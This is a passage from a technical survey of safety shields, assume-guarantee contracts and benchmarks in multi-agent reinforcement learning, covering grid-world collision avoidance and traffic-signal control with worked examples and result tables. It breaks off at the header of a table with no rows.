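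Many real teams have agents with different abilities. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, address this by writing contracts for subtasks rather than for agents. Each contract has an automaton, a time limit and a required success probability, and any agent that can meet these terms may take on the subtask. In one test, three agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. After almost a million training steps, the king still managed to press its first plate only 1% of the time. The algorithm switched to another route through the maze and later reassigned some of the subtasks there to different pieces. In three other test environments, the trained teams completed the task in every final evaluation run.

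These contracts avoid circular promises because only one subtask is active at a time and idle agents must not interfere with it. Rooms that share walls can't meet that condition, since heat passes through the walls even when a heater is idle. The success probabilities are estimates from simulated runs, and Klukas and Neary point out that they are not certified worst-case lower bounds.

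## Grid worlds and conflicts between simultaneous moves

On a grid, two moves that are each safe alone can cause a collision when made at the same time. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) defines such a world as a rectangular grid with obstacles in some cells. At each step, all agents simultaneously move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put. A collision occurs when two agents are in the same cell after a move. Each agent has a target cell and observes the cells within a fixed radius, plus a rough direction to its target, such as "up and to the left".

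Under this rule, two agents in adjacent cells may swap places, although real robots would hit each other. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) counts such a swap as a collision too. This difference matters a lot in the swap task of Kazemi and colleagues.

### The swap task

The grid in this task has 12 cells, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 ways to place two agents in different cells. Each agent has five possible moves, so the pair has 25 joint moves in every position, which gives 3,300 combinations of position and joint move.

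The agents start three rows apart in the middle column. If both walk straight ahead, they are in adjacent cells after one step, have swapped cells after two, and have both arrived after three. They never share a cell, so if swapping is legal, the task requires no coordination. If swapping counts as a collision, at least one agent has to leave the middle column, and the pair needs at least five steps. The agents learned to go around opposite edges, which takes five. Kazemi and colleagues call this plan optimal, which suggests that their simulator forbids swapping, but they say only that the agents avoid each other.

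The printed requirements do not settle the matter:

$$\phi_1 = (A_2 \Rightarrow \Diamond B_1), \qquad \phi_2 = (A_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond B_2).$$

Here $B_i$ means that agent $i$ is at its target, and $A_i$ stands for knowledge of agent $i$'s path. Neither formula mentions collisions. Read literally, two agents that crash and then carry on to their targets satisfy both. A complete statement of the task would need an "always" part:

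$$\Box^n \neg\,\text{collision} \;\wedge\; \Diamond^n B_1 \;\wedge\; \Diamond^n B_2.$$

Without it, the simulator has to enforce the rule, for instance by ending the run at a crash so that neither agent arrives. Knowing the other agent's path gives each agent the information it needs to avoid a collision, but doesn't require it to do so.

Reusing one agent's policy for the other also requires choosing the right symmetry. Rotating the grid by a half-turn swaps the two starting cells and sends the agents along opposite edges. Reflecting the grid top to bottom swaps the starting cells too, but it would send both agents along the left edge, where they would meet head-on, even though each route would be fine for an agent alone on the grid.

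Kazemi and colleagues tested the policies before training and after every 100,000 training steps, up to 500,000, and plotted the results of 20 training runs. Nothing in the tests was random, so every score was either 0 or 1. A score of 1 is more informative here than on the other two tasks, because a single run proves that the plan works, whereas a thousand random runs only give an estimate. However, the proof covers only one of the 132 placements. The task also provides little evidence about how loose the product bound becomes with uncertain moves or more agents. An exhaustive search through 3,300 combinations would find the same plan almost instantly, so the ten minutes of training are mainly useful for checking that the learning method reaches a known answer.

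### Shields, and the problem of splitting them

Kazemi and colleagues do not limit how often their agents collide during training, whereas a shield prevents collisions from the first step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two designs. Pre-shielding removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while post-shielding lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

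To build a shield, a program starts with all states that satisfy the requirement. It deletes every state from which no available joint action is certain to stay in the set, and repeats this until no more states need deleting. The shield permits only actions certain to keep the system in the remaining states. The repetition matters when agents have momentum, because a crash can become unavoidable several steps before it happens.

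A shield for a team has to deal with actions whose safety depends on what somebody else does at the same moment. Adalat and colleagues give a minimal example with two agents and two actions each. In grid terms, the agents stand on either side of an empty cell, and each can wait or enter:

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 enters** | safe, highest reward | collision |

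A central shield that sees both choices can permit all three safe combinations. If the agents cannot communicate, each has its own shield with its own list of permitted actions. Any action on one list can occur together with any action on the other, so the permitted combinations form a complete rectangle in the table. The three safe cells don't form a rectangle, so the separate shields must forbid at least one of them.

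The loss depends on which of the other agent's actions each shield must guard against. If each shield must guard against everything the other agent could physically do, neither agent may enter, which leaves only one of the three safe combinations, and not the best one. If agent 2's shield always makes it wait, agent 1's shield can permit both actions. Together the shields then allow two safe combinations, including the best one. Giving agent 2 the right of way instead also preserves two combinations but loses the best one.

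A *factorised shield* is a set of shields, one per agent, each permitting only actions that are safe in combination with any actions the other agents are permitted to take. Adalat and colleagues use the term for the strictest case, in which the other agents may do anything the environment allows. Much of the research on multi-agent shields is about finding better sets of permitted actions for each agent than this case gives, and about the computation needed to find them.

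### One shield for everybody, or one for each area

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) first presents a central shield that checks the agents' joint action. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and penalises every agent whose choice it changes. In the introductory example, two agents share a corridor of six cells, and the shield observes only the distance between them. If one agent tries to step into the other's cell, the shield makes it stay where it is and penalises it.

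A central shield has the same scaling problem as a central controller, and on the grid maps the program could not build one for more than two agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also divided the map into three-by-three blocks of cells, with a shield for each block. These "factored shields" each cover an area of the map, unlike a factorised shield, which has one part per agent. An agent crossing between blocks must leave one shield and join another, and it stays where it is if either shield disallows the move.

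The tests used four maps of buildings and campuses, with two agents on each. An agent gained 100 points for reaching the target and lost 1 for each ordinary move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The agents learned with CQ-learning, a variant of Q-learning in which an agent takes the others into account only where it has detected conflicts. The table gives average results after 1,000 training episodes, with the number of collisions in brackets. Both kinds of shield prevented every collision.

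| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 (0.4) | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 (0.2) | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 (0.9) | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 (0.3) | 12.0 | 14.0 |

The second column is available only because the maps are small, and it makes the other columns much easier to interpret. On the MIT map, the agents still took ten steps more than necessary with the central shield, although it appears to be a large improvement. Plain independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings, took only 20.8 steps there and had no collisions, even without a shield. On the SUNY map, it had 72.6 collisions.

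ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that raising the collision penalty for independent learners, instead of using a shield, did not reliably eliminate collisions. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some agents learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets.

Factored shields also prevented collisions among four agents in a navigation task with positions rounded to a tenth of a unit. Over 20,000 training episodes, shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the second layout, though.

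The borders between blocks probably explain why factored shields needed more steps than the central shield on all four maps. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes what happens when one agent is about to leave a block and another tries to move into its cell. The block's shield has no information about whether the next block will admit the first agent, so it holds the second one back. Xiao and colleagues instead give each agent a shield that merges with others nearby and splits off again when the agents separate. If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield, with the same computing problem.

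To keep the computation manageable, their shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that such a shield does not guarantee safety indefinitely. This seems right, because Xiao and colleagues' proof covers the steps within each shield's horizon but doesn't show that a safe action still exists when the next shield takes over. A fast-moving agent could be safe for five steps and certain to crash on the sixth. In Xiao and colleagues' tests with known dynamics, however, up to 12 agents moved through continuous space without a collision.

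### Shields without communication

The shields described so far need a channel between agents or a coordinator that sees several of them. Melcer and colleagues remove this need by splitting a finished central shield into one shield per agent. Together, the split shields must permit a rectangle of joint actions, as in the table above. Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next internal state from its own observations, without being told what the others did.

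The algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time. It accepts an action only if all the new combinations are safe and no agent loses track of the shield's state. For the two agents beside the empty cell, suppose the algorithm starts with both waiting. Adding "enter" for agent 1 creates one new combination, which is safe. Adding "enter" for agent 2 would then create two, and one of them is a collision, so the algorithm rejects it. Agent 1 now has the right of way, but agent 2 would have it if the algorithm had considered agent 2 first. The result is always safe, but it may exclude the best joint action because the order is arbitrary and ignores reward.

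Melcer and colleagues tested this on versions of the same four maps, which range from 8 × 10 to 10 × 23 cells. Their shield uses only the agents' relative position, so the same shield works on every map. Building the central version took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took under 30 seconds. Of the 25 joint actions, the central shield permitted 23.30 on average and the split version 22.07, so the split version blocked 72% more (2.93 compared with 1.70). The extra restrictions apply when the agents are close together, where coordination matters most.

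Splitting the shield mostly had a small effect on reward. With fixed starting positions, the average return on the ISR map was 90.4 with the central shield and 89.9 with the split one. On the Pentagon map, splitting the shield lowered the return from 89.0 to 82.0 with fixed starting positions and from 88.4 to 80.3 with random ones. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither version is consistently better. With ten training runs per setting, some of the Pentagon gap may be chance. Neither version allowed any violations. Unshielded agents averaged 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes on the ISR map but none on the MIT and SUNY maps with fixed starts, so a policy can complete testing without violations even when nothing guarantees its safety.

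In a second task, the agents were two particles with momentum that had to swap places without colliding or drifting more than ten units apart in either direction. When they observed their relative position but not their speed, unshielded agents with random starts committed 115.7 violations per 100 episodes. The shields prevented all of these violations because their internal state tracks speed from one position to the next. The split shield earned more reward than the central one, 80.5 against 70.8, so the more permissive central shield isn't always better for learning.

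This method still requires computing a central shield, which it takes as input. The grid shield had 71,130 states before simplification, for only two agents. The method also depends on a correct model. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they got them right. The proof would have held for the faulty versions too, because it applies to the model and not the simulator.

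### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by giving the agents contracts. They number the agents, and each may rely only on guarantees from agents with lower numbers. This rules out circular reasoning, as in the ordered proofs described earlier.

Their main example is a line of cars rather than a grid. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every second it brakes, coasts or accelerates, and each gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Separate shields fail at first because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it is out of control and may hit the one in front. The solution is to number the cars from the back and build each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind must then guarantee this.

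Separate shields were much faster to compute than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents, but stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap cut to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it were enough for a line of ten cars. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten storage units, the shields took less than a second.

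Shielding reduced performance in the first example, where the agents had to minimise the total gap between cars. The best shielded policy had a total gap of 26,435, compared with 16,854 for the best unshielded policy, whose cars drove very close together and risked crashing. In the chemical plant, however, the shielded agents performed best.

Someone has to devise the promises. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and call finding them "an art". Their two examples have a natural order, since cars follow one another and chemicals flow downstream. Agents on a grid may need to give way to each other at different places. A fixed order can still produce a safe shield on a grid, but it may rule out useful behaviour.

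### Promises certified together

Adalat and colleagues remove the fixed order. A contract in their method contains one promise for each agent, and a program certifies all the promises at once. It first checks that together they imply the global requirement. It then combines the environment's states with an automaton for each promise and repeatedly deletes states, as in ordinary shield construction. A state remains only if some non-empty rectangle of joint actions keeps every possible successor among the remaining states. If the starting state remains, the program certifies the contract and gives each agent its side of the rectangle as its list of permitted actions.

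In an invented example where this is necessary, four agents fill a two-by-two block, and each must advance one cell clockwise at every step. A move fails if the agent ahead does not leave its cell. No agent can make the first promise, because its success depends on the agent ahead. Checking the promises jointly shows that they hold if all four agents move.

The program searches for contracts before training by trying combinations of short formulas. During training, a second program chooses among the certified contracts based on the team's recent reward, switching only between episodes. This method can therefore try several rectangles and keep the one that earns the most reward, whereas Melcer and colleagues' algorithm picks one arbitrarily. In the two-agent example, the promise "agent 2 always waits" recovers the best joint action.

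The tests covered six environments, most of them grids:

| Environment | Setting | What must always hold | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | 7 × 4 grid, three agents | the runner has a way back through each door until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | warehouse, two robots | an empty robot does not keep blocking one that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |
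| Connector | 5 × 5 grid, two agents that lay paths | each agent's reserved route stays clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | 7 × 3 railway grid, two trains | no train is in deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 × 5 grid, two agents | no agent makes a failed attempt to lift food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Car Platoon | two controlled cars behind a lead car | each gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 |

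In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates, while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Each door is open only while its assigned holder stands on the matching plate. The agents' moves take effect one after another in random order, and a move into a wall, a closed door or an occupied cell fails. An episode lasts at most 150 steps. Write $Z$ for "the goal has been reached". For door $k$, let $I_k$ mean that the runner is in the doorway, $A_k$ that it is past the door, and $B_k$ that it can get back to the near side. The requirement is

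$$\Box \bigwedge_{k \in \{0,1\}} \big( (\neg Z \wedge (I_k \vee A_k)) \rightarrow B_k \big).$$

If the runner's shield must allow for anything the holders might do, the runner can never go through a door, because a holder might step off its plate and trap it. The certified contract requires each holder not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal. The runner is responsible for the return-route requirement, and its shield can now let it through an open door.

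Pressure Plate, RWARE and Connector have no factorised shield in Adalat and colleagues' strict sense. In RWARE, a robot blocking the way and a robot carrying a shelf may have to make compatible moves in the same step, and no move by the blocking robot is safe against every move by the other. In Connector, an agent has no action that forces a teammate off its reserved route. The contract shields still give each agent a separate list of permitted actions, which is possible because each list has to be safe only against teammates that keep their promises.

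On the three tasks where an ordinary factorised shield exists, the contracts improved the reward and brought it close to that of a shielded central controller. The comparison is less informative for Pressure Plate, because the ordinary shield there used a substitute rule that forbade the runner from entering either doorway, so the runner could not complete the task.

Pressure Plate also doesn't seem to need circular promises. A holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do, and only the runner relies on anyone else, so ordering the holders first and the runner last should be enough.

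The search is less automatic than it appears from the table. It covered only two contracts for Pressure Plate. In the other tasks, the program assembled promises from ready-made statements such as "this train yields to that one" or "this robot yields in the queue". A designer who supplies such statements has already done much of the work that Brorholt and colleagues did by hand. Of the hundreds of certified contracts, at most two per task contained promises stricter than the global requirement.

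Training with contracts took about half an hour to an hour per run, no longer than with ordinary shields, but these times exclude the search for contracts. Certification works on the joint states of all agents, so the computation it needs grows much as a central shield's does. The two car experiments illustrate the difference, as Brorholt and colleagues had ten cars with speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second, while Adalat and colleagues had three cars with speeds from 0 to 2. Neither method needs communication at run time if each agent can determine its permitted actions from its own observations.

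### What small grids can test

Grid worlds are good for studying conflicts between simultaneous moves because a failed run has few possible causes. A researcher can replay a failed run on the swap task cell by cell to find the first bad move. They can also list every joint action that a shield blocks and check whether each block was necessary. In larger simulations, a poor result might come from the shield, the learning algorithm, the sensors or the physics, and these causes are hard to separate.

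Small grids also make it possible to evaluate policies exactly without training them. Yang and Yoshida use PRISM, a program that computes probabilities from a complete model, to find the best and worst cases over every policy that a shield permits. In one example, two agents receive observations that never change, so they are effectively blind. A shield that counts steps still guides them to their targets, and PRISM computes a collision probability of zero even in the worst case.

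This kind of check can reveal drawbacks that don't show up in a collision count. Yang and Yoshida ran agents that chose at random among their permitted actions on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. In the table, "shield failure" means that the shield found no action it could guarantee to be safe. The shielded results are for the more permissive of their two designs.

| Agents | Sight radius | Collisions | Shield failures | All reached target |
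|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no shield | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

None of the shielded teams had a collision. But with three agents and a sight radius of one cell, the shield ran out of actions it could guarantee were safe in 41% of runs. A real robot would still have to do something at that point, without that guarantee. The more conservative design never ran out of safe actions, but it often made agents stay put, and in the same setting all three reached their targets in only 0.6% of runs.

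These experiments limit how far the agents can see, but their observations are accurate. Real sensors also make mistakes, and a shield that receives the wrong position may permit a collision. Differences between agents' observations are also a problem, even when each observation is accurate. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information, which most real tasks do not allow.

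Motion on a grid is also much simpler than real motion. A grid agent stops instantly and is always in exactly one cell, while a robot needs distance to brake and can be partly in two places. The momentum task of 2022 adds some of this, but positions and speeds are still whole numbers. The guarantee weakens when the dynamics are unknown. Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the agents' movements and built shields from its predictions. The safety rate stayed above 90% with up to eight agents, whereas the same kind of shield with known dynamics had prevented every collision. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis likewise try to learn a shield where no model or safety requirement is supplied.

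Scale is the hardest limitation to dismiss. Ignoring walls, two agents on a 10 × 23 grid have about 53,000 joint positions, and four have about 2.7 billion. Results with two or three agents show that a method handles a conflict correctly, but they are little help in judging whether anyone could compute the same shield for a warehouse with a hundred robots. Brorholt and colleagues' test with ten cars is the best evidence that separate shields can avoid this growth, but it depends on a simple chain of neighbours that a crowded warehouse does not have.

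Researchers who use small tasks can reply that a method that fails on a solvable problem is unlikely to work on a harder one. This argument is strongest when they compare their results with the known optimum, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did. Without that comparison, the agents on the MIT map would have looked both safe and competent, and nobody would have noticed their ten wasted steps.

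## Traffic lights on a street grid

Researchers can compute the best possible plan for a small grid world and compare a learned policy with it. They can rarely do this for a network of junctions with random arrivals, so they compare learned traffic controllers with simple timing rules. Each traffic light divides green time among the roads that meet at its junction, and the cars it releases reach the next junction a little later. The lights affect one another through these cars, whereas agents moving on a grid can collide.

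### From a junction to an agent

The agent at a junction controls the junction's *phases*. A phase is a set of traffic movements that can have green at the same time without conflict, as Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *VissimRL*, which connects learning algorithms to the commercial traffic simulator Vissim. While one phase is green, the others are red. A simple crossing has a north–south phase and an east–west phase, and larger junctions add phases for left turns.

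Chang and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can control green time. It can pick any phase every few seconds, decide only whether to keep the current phase or move to the next one in a fixed order, or set the length of each green before it starts. The agent usually observes the queue on each approach, the current phase and the time since the last change. Its reward is typically a penalty for queues or waiting time, sometimes with a bonus for each car that gets through.

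Cars from outside the network usually arrive at random around some average rate, but cars from another junction arrive in bunches because its light held them back and then released them together. Neighbouring agents can therefore help each other just by timing their lights. Chang and colleagues trained agents on three junctions 300 metres apart, with traffic moving at 50 km/h, so a car needs 21.6 seconds to travel between neighbouring junctions. The agents learned to turn the second light green 20 seconds after the first. On the main road, greens lasted 23 seconds and reds 17, fairly close to the 3:2 ratio of main-road to side-street traffic. However, these agents observed the whole network, much more than the agents of Kazemi and colleagues can see.

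### Sending and receiving flows

A green light helps only if there is room on the road ahead. The *cell transmission model*, which Carlos Daganzo introduced in 1994, captures this without tracking individual cars. It divides each road into short cells and records the traffic density in each. Su and Deng (2026) built their simulator *LightSim* on this model.

For a single lane with density $k$, in cars per metre, a cell's sending flow $S$ is the most traffic it can pass on per second, and its receiving flow $R$ is the most it can accept:

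$$S(k) = \min(v k,\; Q), \qquad R(k) = \min\big(Q,\; w\,(k_{\text{jam}} - k)\big).$$

Here $v$ is the speed of free traffic, $Q$ is the lane's capacity and $k_{\text{jam}}$ is the density of a standing queue. The constant $w$ is the speed at which a disturbance travels backwards through congested traffic. The flow from cell $i$ into cell $i+1$ is the smaller of the two:

$$q_{i \to i+1} = \min\big(S(k_i),\; R(k_{i+1})\big).$$

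At a junction, a signal variable multiplies the sending flow by 1 on green and by 0 on red. The share of cars that turn each way also limits the flow.

Su and Deng use $v = 13.89$ metres per second (50 km/h), $w = 5.56$ metres per second, $Q = 0.5$ cars per second and $k_{\text{jam}} = 0.15$ cars per metre. Suppose the cell before a green light has a density of 0.05 cars per metre. It could send $13.89 \times 0.05 = 0.69$ cars per second, but the capacity limits this to 0.5. If the cell beyond the light has a density of 0.12, it can accept only $5.56 \times (0.15 - 0.12) = 0.17$ cars per second, so one car gets through every six seconds. If that cell is completely jammed, no cars get through during the green.

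With these values, a queue of 20 cars in a single lane at jam density is 133 metres long. A limit of 20 cars would therefore keep the queue from reaching the previous junction on a 150-metre block, but not on a 100-metre one.

### Nine junctions and a limit of 20 cars

In the traffic task of Kazemi and colleagues, each agent receives one of three queue levels from every neighbour. The highest level, above 20 cars, means the run has already failed, so in a successful run each neighbour sends one of only two levels. Even the middle junction, which has four neighbours, therefore has to distinguish only 16 combinations. Kazemi and colleagues estimated the satisfaction probability, with a 95% confidence interval, from 1,000 simulated runs at each stage of training.

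The difficulty of this task depends on how many cars arrive. Kazemi and colleagues' paper does not state the arrival rate, the discharge rate or the length of a time step in seconds, so a reader would have to look for them in the published code.

Suppose that two single-lane approaches share one green, which discharges 0.5 cars per second, and that 0.3 cars per second arrive on each approach. Then 0.6 cars arrive every second and at most 0.5 leave. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two queues and both start empty, then after $t$ seconds

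$$x_1(t) + x_2(t) \;\ge\; (0.3 + 0.3 - 0.5)\,t = 0.1\,t.$$

After 400 seconds at least 40 cars are waiting across the two approaches, so at least one queue must exceed 20 immediately afterwards. No policy can prevent this, not even a central controller with perfect information. If the limit applied to both approaches together, the run would fail after 200 seconds.

Whether 100 steps are enough to reach that point depends on the length of a step:

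| Length of a step | Duration of 100 steps | Minimum total queue at the end | Can any policy meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 10 cars | yes |
| 5 seconds | 500 seconds | 50 cars | no |
| 15 seconds | 1,500 seconds | 150 cars | no |

So the same junction, with the same traffic and the same controller, could score 1 or 0.

Even when demand is below capacity, the controller has to avoid switching too often. Suppose only 0.2 cars per second arrive on each of two approaches, and each switch stops all traffic for 5 seconds (3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in all directions). A full cycle has two switches, so it loses 10 seconds. Cars arrive at a total of 0.4 per second and leave at 0.5 per second during green, so the light must be green for one approach or the other at least 80% of the time, which requires a cycle of at least 50 seconds. A light that switches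 after every 5 seconds of green spends half its time switching. It discharges at most 0.25 cars per second, so one queue must exceed 20 cars within about 270 seconds.

The satisfaction probability therefore depends on both the controller and the demand. A controller may score low because the task was impossible, or high because traffic was light. Su and Deng's results for a single junction show the same dependence. With demand at 70% of capacity, their learned controller finished with 17 cars queueing and a fixed timing plan with 21. At 130% of capacity, the queues were 180 and 287. A strict queue limit could easily give both controllers a perfect score at 70% and zero at 130%, even though the learned controller left shorter queues at both levels.

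Kazemi and colleagues compare their method with independent Q-learning, but not with a fixed timing plan or any other standard rule for traffic lights, so it is hard to tell how much of the traffic score to credit to the learned policy. Reporting the score of a simple timing plan on the same traffic would help.

### Temporal logic in traffic control

The requirement comes from control theory. In *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues (2014) argued that conventional methods pursue a narrow set of goals, such as maximum throughput, while temporal logic can express many others. One of their examples is "whenever this road becomes congested, it eventually clears". Their method constructs a controller from a known model rather than by learning. The controller satisfies the formula on every run, whatever the initial queues, as long as arrivals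 stay within stated bounds.

Their model borrows the idea of limited road space from the cell transmission model, but it has one queue per road instead of many cells. When a road $\ell$ has green, the number of cars that leave it in one step is

$$\min\Big\{\, x_\ell,\;\; c_\ell,\;\; \min_k \frac{\alpha_{\ell k}}{\beta_{\ell k}}\,\big(x_k^{\text{cap}} - x_k\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the queue on $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ is the most cars that can leave it in one step. The inner minimum is taken over the roads $k$ that cars from $\ell$ turn into. Road $k$ has $x_k^{\text{cap}} - x_k$ free spaces, and a fraction $\alpha_{\ell k}$ of them is available to cars from $\ell$. The fraction of cars leaving $\ell$ that turn into $k$ is $\beta_{\ell k}$.

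Dividing by $\beta_{\ell k}$ means that a nearly full road can hold up cars headed for other roads. Suppose 12 cars are waiting, up to 8 could leave, and a quarter of them want to turn into a road with one free space. Only $1/0.25 = 4$ cars leave. One takes the free space and three go elsewhere. The rest are stuck behind a car that can't turn, even if every other road is empty.

Coogan and colleagues keep the computation manageable by using a regularity in this model. Extra cars on one road can lengthen or shorten another road's queue at the next step, but the direction of the effect is always the same for a given pair of roads. The program can therefore take a range of possible queue lengths and find the longest and shortest possible next queue on each road by checking two extreme cases. The work needed to bound the next state grows only in proportion to the number of roads.

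When a road at the edge of the network is full, the model turns new cars away and doesn't count them in any queue. A queue limit equal to the road's capacity would therefore always hold, however bad the traffic was outside the network. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring waiting at the boundary separately.

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, brought learning into this line of work. Their network has two junctions, and each light chooses between a main road and a side road every 15 seconds. They divided the possible queues on the four roads into 4, 5, 2 and 2 ranges, which gives 80 combinations. With the four possible settings of the two lights, the model has 320 states. The requirement has three parts:

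- From some point on, the queues on both main-road sections stay at or below 30 cars.
- The queue on each side road falls to 10 cars or fewer again and again.
- When the main road loses its green at the second junction, it stays red for at least three steps, so that pedestrians have 45 seconds to cross.

The automaton for this formula has 37 states, so the learner works with $320 \times 37 = 11{,}840$ combined states. A plan that switched both lights every three steps failed because one main-road queue stayed above 30. A policy computed from a rough traffic model did much better but still didn't satisfy the formula. After further learning on the accurate model, the policy often satisfied it.

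Sadigh and colleagues remark that a poor controller at the start of learning is rarely a serious concern in traffic, since "the cost is only increased delay and congestion". This is true of the queue conditions but not of the pedestrian condition. Their learner discovers the pedestrian condition, like the others, through penalties, and it chooses actions at random while it explores. On a real street it could turn the light green for cars while somebody was still crossing, unless something outside the learner enforced the crossing time.

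Later researchers in this line divided large networks into parts. *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic* (Nour and Zaki, 2021) describes work in which contracts between neighbouring parts set how much traffic one sends and how much road space the other supplies. Kazemi and colleagues apply a similar idea to single junctions, using assume-guarantee contracts.

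### Benchmarks and the max-pressure rule

Machine-learning researchers working on traffic lights mostly wanted to shorten journeys. *Expression might be enough* (2021) describes average travel time as the most frequently used measure. They tested their methods on artificial grids, often four by four, and on traffic data from cities such as Hangzhou and New York.

Shared test suites made these results easier to compare. RESCO, which James Ault and Guni Sharon released in 2021, combines artificial grids with junctions from Cologne and Ingolstadt. *LibSignal* (2022) runs the same controllers in different simulators. In its tests, travel time and queue length mostly agreed, but delay sometimes differed because the library estimates it from average speed rather than each car's actual journey. Of the two simulators from 2026, LightSim gives up detail for speed, simulating a single junction at over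 20,000 steps per second, while VissimRL gives learners access to Vissim's more realistic driver behaviour.

Two hand-written controllers appear in most comparisons. Fixed timing repeats the same greens whatever the traffic does. The *max-pressure* rule reacts to queues. It began as a way to schedule packets in communication networks, as *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) recounts, and Pravin Varaiya published the version for traffic lights in 2013. In its simplest form, the pressure of a phase $\sigma$ is

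$$\gamma_\sigma = \sum_{(\ell, m) \in \sigma} (q_\ell - q_m),$$

where each pair $(\ell, m)$ is a movement from road $\ell$ to road $m$, and $q_\ell$ and $q_m$ are the queues on those roads. The rule gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. Fuller versions also weight each movement by its discharge rate and take turning shares into account.

Suppose the north–south phase would release queues of 12 and 9 cars into roads where 10 and 8 cars are already waiting. Its pressure is $2 + 1 = 3$. The east–west phase would release queues of 7 and 5 cars into roads with 1 and 2 cars, so its pressure is $6 + 3 = 9$. East–west gets the green although fewer cars are waiting there, because the roads they would enter are emptier.

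Each junction needs data only on its own queues and those on the next roads, which is roughly the information that Kazemi and colleagues give their agents in coarser form. Under certain conditions, including that roads never fill up and that changing the lights wastes no time, max-pressure is guaranteed to keep queues from growing without bound whenever any controller could. The guarantee sets no specific limit on queue length, so queues could still reach 20 or more.

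Learned controllers do not always beat the max-pressure rule. In *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), a learned controller matched the best fixed plan on travel time, but max-pressure did better than both. In a second test, with adjacent junctions, the learned controller had shorter travel times than max-pressure, but cars waited less under max-pressure. The max-pressure lights did not coordinate with their neighbours.

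Learned controllers did better than fixed timing in more recent tests, but by widely varying margins. Chang and colleagues simulated an hour of peak traffic at five junctions near a motorway interchange in Taoyuan, Taiwan. A learned controller cut the average delay per vehicle by 63%, from 560 seconds with fixed timing to 209 seconds. They did not test max-pressure. Su and Deng trained one policy for all 16 junctions of a four-by-four grid, and it let 15,528 vehicles through, compared with 3,229 for fixed timing. In another of their tests on the same grid, fixed timing let 18,056 vehicles through, and a different kind of learned controller let through only 9% more.

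Part of the explanation is that some fixed-timing plans are better than others. Su and Deng took the average timing that their controller had learned for a single junction, about 20 seconds of green for one direction and 17.5 for the other, and replayed it in SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator that models individual vehicles. Average delay fell to 27.5 seconds, from 136 under the baseline of 30 seconds of green each way. The replayed plan was also fixed and could not react to traffic, so the improvement came from shorter greens that matched the demand better. A traffic engineer might have found a similar plan without machine learning.

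*sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of standard controllers for SUMO, leaves reinforcement learning out of its comparison because learned controllers need so much training and tuning that their results depend heavily on how they were configured for the particular scenario.

### How lost time changes the ranking

When a light turns green, drivers need a moment to start moving. Traffic engineers call this *lost time*. LightSim leaves it out by default, which favours controllers that switch often. Su and Deng then added 2 seconds of lost time per switch, together with random arrivals, and repeated their test at a single junction:

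| Controller | Average delay, default model | Average delay with lost time and random arrivals |
|---|---|---|
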